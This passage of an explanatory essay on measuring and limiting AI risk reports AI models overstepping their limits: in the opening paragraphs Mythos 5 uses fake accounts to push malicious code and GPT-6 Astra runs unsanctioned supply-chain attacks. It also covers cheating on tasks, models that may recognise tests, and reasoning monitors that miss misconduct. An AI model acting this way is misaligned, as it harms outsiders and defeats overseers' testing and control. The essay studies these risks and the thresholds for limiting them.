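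Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. AISI's caution seems right, because either explanation would account for the improvement. Testers would need scenarios that the newer models can't tell from real work, and those get harder to build as models improve.

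By contrast, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more unsanctioned attacks from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than from two of its predecessors. This result is also hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently when it believes they are real. The attacks broke its instructions whether or not it believed the results were real.

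The people who build, test or run a model are best placed to reduce this risk. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and several similar incidents in 2026. Monitoring also affects how soon anyone notices the harm. Mythos 5 acted between 25 and 28 July, by XenoSpectrum's account, and AISI's security team noticed on the 28th. A model that covered its tracks could have continued for longer. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also fail when its reasoning has led it to conclude, wrongly, that its actions are acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed another Mythos 5 incident for this reason.

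AISI could still end the run, so most of what happened was reversible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats from misaligned models separately. The distinction is useful because once a model is running on computers that nobody can find or switch off, its developer can no longer correct it and try again.

### Misuse: how much help, and how often

In misuse, the danger comes from a person, so a developer can test for it by hiring people to play the attacker. But real attackers keep inventing new approaches after the test, so a good result gradually goes out of date.

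Testers need to know how much a model would add to what an attacker could already do. Researchers call this uplift. A chatbot that repeats a library book provides little uplift, while one that finds the mistake in an attacker's failed experiment could provide a lot. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Both judgments are about the model's ability, so they apply even if its safeguards block every request.

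Testers also need to know how often the safeguards fail. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, has people and automated attacks try to get past them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. It also gives the share of runs in which a model cheats on ordinary tasks, which Gray Swan counts as a loss-of-control risk. These are the results for three models released in November 2026:

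| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed about twice as often on biological weapons as on chemical ones, so a model can resist one kind of misuse better than another. The gap between developers also depends on the harm. Gemini 4 Neon's rate was about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's for chemical misuse, twice for biological misuse and ten times for cheating. A low cheating rate doesn't show that a model will stay under control in every setting, because Gray Swan's 25 scenarios cover ordinary tasks, whereas AISI saw GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, attack outsiders during hacking challenges.

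Even a 1.4% failure rate can give attackers a good chance of success, because they can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. At Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 5.7%, it is about 95%. The true figures could be higher, because attackers learn from their failures, or lower, because a developer can close an account after the first few suspicious requests. The rate per attempt is therefore most useful when reported with the number of attempts an attacker can make.

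People who get past the safeguards can still fail to carry out an attack. A rough estimate of the extra harm is therefore the number of people who try, times their chance of getting past the safeguards, times the amount the model's help raises their chance of a successful attack. Suppose 1,000 people a year try, half of them eventually get past, and the model's help raises each one's chance of success from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000. The model then adds one attack every ten years on average. If a new version gives twice as much help, it adds one every five years, even if its safeguards fail at the same rate.

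Developers share the work of reducing misuse with others, such as bank staff who check unusual payments and suppliers who screen orders for dangerous materials. Victims usually discover an attack soon after it happens, though fraud and spying can stay hidden for months. The developer can then block the attacker's account or strengthen a filter, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Some harm also can't be undone, such as deaths and the theft of secret data.

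### Social disruption: when every answer is acceptable

A company's chatbot might help put thousands of people out of work even if every answer it gives customers is correct and polite. No single answer causes that harm, so testers won't find it by checking answers one at a time.

The same problem arises with software that makes mistakes. Suppose ten employers each use hiring software that wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. If the ten programs make unrelated mistakes, almost no good applicant will be rejected by all ten. But if the employers all use the same model, it may reject the same 5% every time, and those people can't get a job at any of the ten. The error rate is 5% in both cases, so testing one employer's software couldn't show which case applies.

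Researchers have to measure social disruption across populations. In October 2026, Revelio Labs reported that call center employment had fallen after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call center jobs found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, a loss that a count of jobs alone would miss.

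The Philippine industry association, by contrast, says its contact center and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of roughly 3%, The Straits Times reported. The two sets of figures can both be right, because the Philippine count includes other outsourced office work and some jobs may have moved there from richer countries. But moving jobs wouldn't explain a fall in the worldwide total, so Revelio's figure is the better reason to suspect that AI is having an effect. A firmer answer would require comparing similar firms that adopted chatbots at different times.

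Usually nobody is trying to defeat a measurement like this, although an industry association has an interest in looking healthy. The harder problem is assigning responsibility. If one of five chatbot makers withdraws its product, call centers can buy from the other four, and employment hardly changes. Each maker can truthfully say its own product makes almost no difference. All five products would pass a limit on each one's separate effect, even if together they had done great damage.

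Experiments can reveal some of these effects earlier. *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) studied four simulated settings in which users shared a resource. The group did worse when each user had a separate AI agent than when one agent served everybody.

Loyal agents could produce such a result. Suppose ten farms share a well. Pumping an extra load of water earns a farm $1,000 but does $3,000 of damage to the well, which the farms share equally at $300 each. An agent serving one farm would be right to advise pumping, because its owner gains $700. But if all ten farms follow that advice, each earns $1,000 and loses $3,000, leaving it $2,000 worse off. A single agent working for all ten would advise against pumping, because each load does more damage than it earns. Each of the separate agents would still pass a test of whether it serves its user well.

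Simulations leave out much that matters in real communities, which often make their own rules for shared wells and fisheries. Still, Paliskara and colleagues' result suggests that developers should test agents in groups as well as individually. Most remedies for social disruption depend less on the developer than on tax, competition law, job training and employers' decisions. They also tend to come late, because harm like the loss of call center jobs builds up over years. A government can help displaced workers retrain, but by then some will have lost years of pay, and a town that depended on one employer may not recover.

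### Harms that cross the lines

The AISI incident falls partly under misuse. The attack came from the model, but Anthropic says its ordinary safeguards against hackers would have flagged the behaviour immediately if they had been on. A filter that blocks malicious code can work whether a person or the model had the idea, so a developer that switches such filters off for trusted customers also loses some protection against the model.

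*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control without any AI system trying to seize it. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over those roles, companies and governments will have less reason to do what people want, and people will have less power to make them. Changes in one area can speed up changes in another, for example when companies that run mostly on AI use their wealth to shape the law. The resulting loss of control could be as permanent as a takeover by a single hostile system.

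People could gradually lose control over society through many separate decisions to use AI. This risk is a form of social disruption in its cause and loss of control in its outcome. A threshold based only on whether models disobey would miss it, since every model might be doing exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking broad measures such as AI's share of the economy.

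The main objection is that people with obedient AI advisers would foresee the danger and use those advisers to prevent it. That might happen, but advice to individuals doesn't solve a problem of competition. A firm that keeps its human staff out of concern for democracy may lose customers to one that doesn't. Simulations by Paliskara and colleagues give this reply some support, though only on a small scale. The objection is stronger if governments act while voters and workers still have influence. Kulveit and colleagues offer an argument about incentives, and nobody has yet measured whether the process they describe is under way.

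In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk involves one abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, including manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and economic instability, which together weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. For example, a cyberattack that cuts off electricity for a week is worse in a country where few people trust official announcements and many have no savings.

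Accumulative risk can mix misuse with social disruption. This affects how verdicts on separate harms should be combined, because each harm might look tolerable alone. The argument depends on how fast societies respond. People pass laws, fix software and become harder to fool, and if they do so faster than new harms arrive, the harms don't accumulate. Kasirzadeh shows that such accumulation is possible, but its probability remains unknown.

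Automated AI research creates a different kind of overlap. Imagine a company whose AI agents do the work of 10,000 researchers and obey only its chief executive. They improve the company's models so quickly that no rival or government can keep up. A few people now hold enormous power that they could use against everyone else, even though nobody has lost control of the agents and no outsider has got past a safeguard. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have so far needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. AI that can do those jobs would remove that check.

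Anthropic's *System Card* treats automated research as a separate risk, and assesses it by comparing the model with the company's researchers and measuring how much it speeds up their work. Those measures can show that such power is near, but they don't cover who would direct it. Outside oversight of the people who give the agents their orders would help, and training the agents to refuse an order to seize power illegally might help too. But an agent that can refuse its developer is also harder for that developer to correct, so protecting against a company's leaders in this way may somewhat weaken protection against the model.

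## How much risk is too much, and who decides?

Tests can measure how often a model oversteps its limits or how much it helps an attacker, but somebody has to decide how much of either is acceptable. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have set numerical limits on risk for decades, and some researchers want to do the same for AI.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how several industries set limits on risk. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. At that limit, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would average one such failure per century.

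The UK nuclear industry sets two limits on the yearly risk that a plant will kill a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a rule known as ALARP that goes back to a British law of 1974. The operator may stop only when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

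Suppose a plant exposes each of 5,000 neighbours to a 1-in-100,000 chance of death every year. Over 40 years it would kill two of them on average, so a filter that halves the risk would save one life. If the regulator values a life at £2 million, the operator would probably have to buy the filter at £3 million but not at £200 million. An advantage of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is that it requires operators to keep reducing risks that are already below the upper limit. Critics call it vague and blame it for excessive caution. They are right that it is vague, because it doesn't set the price above which operators no longer have to buy a safety measure.

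The limits also differ by industry and country. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. British authorities accept a one-in-a-million chance when companies transport dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities reject a one-in-a-billion chance for fixed installations and tunnels.

Regulators can check compliance partly because each limit specifies an event, a period and a group of people. US nuclear regulators, for example, assess the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the whole population within 50 miles. Even so, test flights alone cannot confirm the aviation limit, because 95% confidence would take about three billion flight-hours without a failure.

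Engineers therefore calculate an aircraft's risk from the failure rates of parts they can test. If an aircraft needs at least one of two hydraulic systems, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. That holds only if the failures are independent, but a careless mechanic could damage both systems on the same day. Investigators can later compare the calculation with the accident record. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that an aircraft counts as safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not only because it passed its flight tests.

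AI developers have much less to work with. At the AI Action Summit in 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and UK AISI brought together experts from AI, aviation and nuclear power. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD blog post about the discussion, cautions about comparing AI with the other industries. Participants pointed out that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, are new and constantly changing, so there is little data on past incidents. People can also use them for almost anything, which makes it hard to list what could go wrong.

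Others at the meeting replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. That is a good reason to start discussing limits for AI, but not a reason to trust the first estimates. Reactor designers choose each pump and valve and know what it is for, whereas AI developers have to find out what a model can do after they train it. Koessler and colleagues also say that it is poorly understood why AI systems fail. More years of operation would help, but they wouldn't give AI developers the equivalent of a tested hydraulic system.

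### Expected harm and the probability of catastrophe

A limit on risk can take two main forms. One is a cap on expected harm. For each possible outcome *i*, an analyst multiplies its probability *p* by its severity *s*, then adds the results and compares the total with a limit *L*:

Σ *pᵢsᵢ* ≤ *L*

The other is a cap on the probability that the harm, *S*, reaches a set severity *s\**:

P(*S* ≥ *s\**) ≤ *p\**

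Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models defines risk from misaligned models as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). thezvi accepts this definition but doesn't know how anyone would calculate the total. *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an example of a cap on probability instead, a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that could not have happened without AI.

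A cap on expected harm and a cap on the probability of catastrophe can lead to opposite decisions about the same product. Suppose faulty directions from an AI navigation app cause ten deaths every year. A biology model usually hurts no one, but each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody uses it to start a pandemic that kills ten million people. Both products cause an expected ten deaths a year, so a cap on expected harm would allow both or neither. If the cap were instead a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of killing a million people, the app would meet it and the biology model would exceed it.

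If the deaths fall at random on a population of 100 million, either product gives each person a one-in-ten-million chance of dying, so a person who cared only about surviving the year would have no reason to prefer one product to the other.

But ten million deaths at once would do more damage than ten million separate deaths, because hospitals would close for lack of staff and food deliveries would stop, killing more people. The estimate for the app is also more reliable. Officials can count the app's victims and will notice if ten deaths a year become twenty, but they can't check the odds of a once-in-a-million-years pandemic by counting. If the true chance is a hundred times higher, the biology model's expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year.

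One objection to being stricter about the biology model is that a government that pays more to prevent an expected death from a pandemic than one from bad directions will save fewer lives on average for its money. Over a century, the app kills about 1,000 people, while the biology model has a 99.99% chance of killing nobody. This is a good argument against being stricter only because many people could die at once. But the points about further deaths and unreliable estimates are still reasons to be stricter about the biology model, even for someone who values every life equally.

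Some regulators are much stricter about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule that limits the yearly probability of an accident with 10 × *N* deaths to 10⁻⁵/*N*². The limit is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people and a hundred times lower, 1 in 10 million, for one that kills 100. The rule wasn't written for pandemics, but applied to ten million deaths it would set a limit of 10⁻¹⁷, and no developer could demonstrate a probability that low.

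A probability cap that applies only above a million deaths doesn't cover the navigation app, and it treats a million deaths the same as a billion. Regulators often avoid this by setting a series of caps, with a lower probability for each higher number of deaths. For AI, it would make sense to cap expected harm where failures are common enough to count, and to add probability caps for catastrophes.

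### How small risks add up

A strict limit for each model can still allow a large total risk. If each of fifty models has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. To keep the total at 1 in 10,000, each model would have to stay below about 1 in 500,000.

The total could stay near 1 in 10,000 if the only danger is a flaw that all fifty models would share, as with the two AGIs discussed earlier. A regulator who doesn't know how closely the models are related would be wise to plan for the higher figure.

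The same arithmetic applies to different dangers from one product. US authorities used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and the blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the earlier total of 90. A limit that covers only one danger should therefore be stricter than a limit that covers all of them.

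The time period matters too, because a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 grows to about 0.5% over fifty years. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit AI companies because it matches their business cycle. They add that a terrorist group might need several years to develop a biological weapon, so a 12-month period could miss the attack.

### When the harm is extinction

Expected harm is hard to use when the worst outcome is human extinction. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction means an expected 8,000 deaths a year. A cap of ten expected deaths a year would allow a yearly chance of only one in 800 million.

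That calculation includes only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent future generations, and nobody knows how many people they would include. If the loss is 800 billion lives, the same cap allows a chance of one in 80 billion. If there is no upper limit to the number of future lives, no probability above zero is low enough. The cap would then forbid every advanced model, since nobody can prove that a risk is zero.

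An analyst could ignore future people or give them less weight, but that is an ethical choice and many people would reject it. Counting them fully also increases the possible benefits of AI, because a system that helped prevent a deadly pandemic or a nuclear war might save the same enormous number of future lives. The result would then depend on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

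A cap on the probability of extinction avoids putting a number on the loss. Choosing one in a million over one in a thousand still reflects a view of how bad extinction would be and what people should give up to avoid it, but everyone can see the choice and argue about it. Setting the cap far below what anyone can estimate is of little use. If experts' estimates for a model range from one in a thousand to one in a million, caps of one in ten million and one in a billion will lead to the same decision.

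### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues proposed setting explicit limits on the likelihood and severity of harm accepted from frontier AI. They found in 2024 that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits of this kind. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to say when severe risks would be intolerable, but they could do so by describing a model's abilities instead of estimating risk.

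Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first set a risk threshold, then use it to help choose capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. In the earlier misuse example, a model added one successful attack every ten years. If society would accept only one every twenty years, the developer could work out how much it must reduce the model's help to attackers, or how much more often its safeguards must stop them.

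They give two particularly good reasons for setting the limit in advance. A company that already has an estimate of the risk and wants to release its model will be tempted to decide that the estimate is acceptable. And a company that measures different risks in the same units, such as expected deaths, can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm.

A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each step of an attack, so that no single assessor can easily steer the final estimate. With biological weapons, for example, the steps would run from having the idea to releasing the agent. This helps, but it doesn't protect against a bias that all the assessors share. If five people each report half the true probability for their step, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true risk.

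Because estimates are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without settling them. Crossing a threshold might, for example, require a company to notify its board or run more tests. They also suggest that a threshold could cover only direct effects, such as harm to users or harm by malicious people. That would make it easier to apply, but it would leave out much social disruption, such as workers losing their jobs to AI.

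Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, take a broader view. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* defines intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety and human rights, and includes inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in a society's values. Its categories include discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons of mass destruction and loss of human oversight.

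Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds, because waiting for reliable data on a catastrophe could mean waiting until it happens. To allow for error, they recommend acting well before the point of real danger. For a model whose weights anyone can download, they suggest a limit about halfway to the ability of a human expert. They also suggest that a developer could compare the limit with the highest plausible estimate instead of the average. Suppose a study finds that a model raises novices' success at a dangerous task by 4 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1 to 7. If the limit were 5 points, the model would pass on the average but fail on the highest estimate, and the developer would need a larger study.

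These margins are sensible when a mistake would be irreversible. But Raman and colleagues leave the most contentious numbers blank. One of their sample thresholds refers to AI research that speeds up progress by *y*% and makes loss of control *z*% more likely. They want governments and affected groups to supply these values, and until they do, a model can't fail the paper's broad definition for causing inequality.

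Two years after Koessler and colleagues' paper, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still listed how to tie acceptable risk to actual harm as an unsolved problem. It found that developers mostly relied on capability thresholds and often left out the safety margins that European guidance expects. It also questioned whether cost-benefit analysis suits decisions about frontier AI, because the method deals badly with deep uncertainty and harms that can't be quantified.

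One alternative is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many possible futures and look for one that performs acceptably in most of them, rather than the one with the best average result. A developer might learn, for example, that releasing a model to a few vetted customers has tolerable results whether attackers are skilled or clumsy. Ziosi and colleagues note that such methods remain largely untested for frontier AI.

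### What experts think

The largest body of evidence on expert opinion comes from a survey that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. The participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some of them. These are some of the average ratings:

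| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| A lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes thresholds hard to use | 1.23 |
| Different types of harm should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
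| Panels of governments, companies, academics, affected people and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Between acceptable and unacceptable risk, companies should follow the ALARP rule | 0.90 |
| Nobody may deploy a system that exceeds a risk threshold | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The participants wanted a threshold for unacceptable risk but were evenly balanced on whether crossing it should automatically block a release, perhaps because they also thought risk estimates were unreliable. They did want companies to examine a system that crossed the threshold further before deploying it (1.49). They gave modest support (0.61) to basing AI's risk thresholds on those of other safety-critical industries, but more support (0.82) to the worry that such thresholds may not apply to AI.

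The survey is better evidence of what AI policy specialists think than of what experts in general or the public think. Most of the invitations went to members of an OECD network of AI specialists, and nearly half of the participants who gave a location lived in the United States or Britain. Participants also weren't asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made thresholds seem more popular than they are. Schuett also co-wrote the proposal with Koessler, and the survey used the proposal's definition of a threshold, so agreement with the survey's framework isn't fully independent support for that proposal. The opposition to companies setting thresholds alone is so strong that these weaknesses probably don't explain it.

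### Who may set the limit

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should set risk thresholds. A company gets the revenue from releasing a model, while much of the possible harm would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. This externality gives the company a reason to accept more risk than society would. Ziosi and colleagues observe that aviation avoids this problem because the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, decides what rate of catastrophic accidents is acceptable.

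A company that sets its own safety threshold can also change it. thezvi notes that Anthropic changed the wording of some of its thresholds, and that its threshold for new biological weapons now covers only models that could substitute for scarce human experts. This threshold could miss a model that helps attackers in another way. thezvi expects AI companies to treat their thresholds flexibly, by adjusting them when a model crosses one but looks harmless, and by acting cautiously when a model looks dangerous but doesn't cross one. Flexibility is useful when a threshold is badly written, but outsiders then have to trust the company's judgment, which a threshold should make unnecessary.

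In a survey by Anthropic, itself an AI company, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. This doesn't prove that the companies are incompetent, and they know more about their models than anyone else does. But they can share that knowledge without also deciding how much danger other people should face.

Governments have conflicts of interest too. A government that wants the best military AI before its rivals get it may accept risks that its citizens wouldn't. Countries also differ in how much harm they can withstand. Raman and colleagues point out that a rich country might cope with damage to infrastructure that would be catastrophic elsewhere, so a limit set in Washington may be wrong for people in Dhaka who are exposed to the same model.

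Including the public would help, but the survey's participants rated public input lower (0.66) than input from researchers (1.43) or from the people most affected (1.04). Some worried that most people lack the technical knowledge, which is a weak reason to exclude them from choosing the limit. A person doesn't need to understand neural networks to say whether a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is worth a cheaper legal service. Technical knowledge is essential for estimating whether a model meets the limit. Precise numbers can hide how much a threshold depends on value judgments, according to the OECD blog post.

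### Benefits and people who did not consent

Most people accept the risks of driving because cars are useful. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to its models. According to Webull, a broker that carries company news, Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that its models passed a "societal cost-benefit test", with the benefits of current deployments outweighing the risks it had identified. Anthropic acknowledged that this balance could change.

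The benefits Anthropic has in mind go beyond what customers get from its products. Its February 2026 report lists making risk-reducing practices practical and informing the world about AI among the benefits of its operating as a frontier company. Those benefits may well be real, but they are hard to measure, and Anthropic profits if it passes the test.

A cost-benefit test can include only the dangers that the testers know about, and their estimates of those dangers can change quickly. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026, so its February report appeared while those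 filters were off.

Even a perfectly accurate test would leave a problem of fairness. A model might give 100 million users a benefit worth $100 each per year, or $10 billion in total, while exposing all eight billion people to a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of death, or 800 expected deaths a year. The model passes if the analyst values a life at $10 million, because the deaths then cost $8 billion, but it fails at $15 million, because they cost $12 billion.

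Nearly 99% of the people at risk in this example don't use the model. At the $10 million valuation, the users could in theory pay everyone on Earth $1 for the risk and still have $2 billion left. The test shows that the users gain more than others lose, but nobody makes that payment, so it doesn't show that the others have any reason to agree.

Requiring everyone's consent isn't practical, because one person could then block any technology. Aircraft fly over the houses of people who never fly, and few think this is wrong. But regulators keep the risk to each of these people very small, courts can award them compensation, and voters can replace the government that sets the rules. Some industries face stricter limits where people can't easily protect themselves. Koessler and colleagues report that US oil and gas facilities must meet such limits for vulnerable groups in places like schools,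 hospitals and prisons. Nobody could move away from a worldwide AI catastrophe, so there is a good argument for giving everyone the protection of stricter limits.

Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues would accept a higher limit for a technology with greater benefits, but they want regulators to consider those benefits while choosing the limit. Once the limit is in place, a company could not exceed it by citing the benefits of its latest model, so much of the apparent disagreement between the two groups disappears. Similarly, under the UK nuclear bands, an operator can cite costs only when the risk is below the upper limit.

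Choosing the limit also requires deciding how to weigh benefits. Maritime regulators borrowed aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths, which used airline revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would work as a measure for AI, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to society than it earns the company behind it. Revenue can also overstate the benefit, for example when a profitable product makes its users lonely.

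### Should development wait?

Some people think nobody should take the largest risks until the public agrees. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with large-scale risks, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would remain until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

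Scientific consensus would give some confidence in the estimate of risk, and public support would stand in for consent. Neither condition requires a number, which is an advantage while nobody can estimate the risk well. But the statement doesn't define "broad" or "strong", or specify which public must agree. If 60% of Americans supported superintelligence and most people elsewhere opposed it, each side could claim public support.

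Waiting also harms people who didn't consent to it. If advanced AI would have produced a cure five years sooner, some patients will die because of the delay. This harm is serious, but a society can recover from it more easily than from a loss of control, because it can still decide to proceed. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for systems that could cause permanent harm and weakest for useful systems that people can still correct or switch off.

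Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. But he also wants the leading developers to slow down, and proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. The plan would let the government block risky training, and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

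The plan would give outsiders more power than a company's own cost-benefit test does. It also extends Anthropic's (2026) June proposal for governments. Under that proposal, developers would test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators, disclose the results and answer to the government.

Supporters of a ban could reply that evaluators and waiting periods don't give the public a choice about whether to build superintelligence at all. Critics on the other side think the plan goes too far. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. The worry is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford expensive audits more easily than a small rival can. But it is a less convincing objection to letting the government block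 a training run, since Anthropic would be among the first companies affected.

Amodei compares the view that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster to rolling "grim cosmic dice", and argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. Developers' choices do change the risk, but a government with the power to block a training run would still have to decide how small the risk must be. If the law doesn't set a limit, officials will set one case by case, probably under pressure from a company that has already spent billions of dollars on the model.

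## Can capability levels or comparisons with other models replace a risk threshold?

Even if a government set a limit, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a catastrophe, nobody could test a new model against it before release. Testers can find out within weeks whether a model can spot the mistake in a failed laboratory experiment, but they can't observe how often people will use that ability to cause a disaster. Most developers therefore set thresholds for what a model can do. Some also ask how much danger it adds beyond that of models people can already use.

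### Ability and computing power as stand-ins

Capability thresholds are the most common kind in developers' safety frameworks, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. The Forum accepts that a risk threshold is more closely linked to actual harm, but it considers the risks of advanced AI currently too hard to estimate.

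Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a cruder stand-in for risk. Developers can count it without testing the model, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could build a model as dangerous as one at the threshold with only a ninth of the compute. A compute threshold would also flag many large models for testing that have only harmless abilities. The Forum recommends using compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine.

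Testing abilities directly is better, but the abilities most relevant to AI research and development (R&D) are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A capability threshold also leaves out the conditions of use. The same hacking skill is less dangerous in a model that only a few hospital security teams can use than in one that anyone can download.

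### From tolerated risk to required safeguard

A capability threshold makes sense only as one step in a process. Someone decides how much risk to tolerate, describes how a model could cause the harm, works out what capability would push the risk over the limit, and then chooses safeguards that bring the risk back below it. The table applies these steps to the earlier misuse example, for a society that accepts one extra attack every twenty years.

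| Link | Example | Where judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | One extra successful attack every 20 years | Somebody has to decide what other people should accept |
| Threat model | 1,000 people a year try, and half get past the safeguards | Nobody can count the people who would try |
| Capability threshold | The model raises each person's chance of success by 1 in 10,000 | Testers have to infer that chance from a laboratory exercise |
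| Required safeguard | For a model that helps twice as much, safeguards must stop three-quarters of attackers instead of half | Hired testers may be better or worse than real attackers |

If 4,000 people try instead of 1,000, the same capability threshold allows an attack every five years. The model and its test scores are the same in both cases, so more testing of the model would not reveal the error.

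*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post by the research group SaferAI, argues that a company always chooses a level of risk when it chooses a capability threshold, even if unknowingly. The post describes two people arguing about a set of safeguards. One thinks they are too weak because an attack could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that attack at 5% and finds that risk acceptable. They could agree about what the model can do, so testing its capabilities wouldn't settle their argument.

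Like Koessler and colleagues, SaferAI wants companies to begin with a number for tolerable risk and derive the rest from it. SaferAI concedes in its post that the estimates would be poor at first, as they were in the nuclear industry, where publishing them let outsiders find the mistakes. A bad number can give false confidence, but a company that keeps its number implicit can make the same mistakes without anyone outside being able to correct them.

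### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

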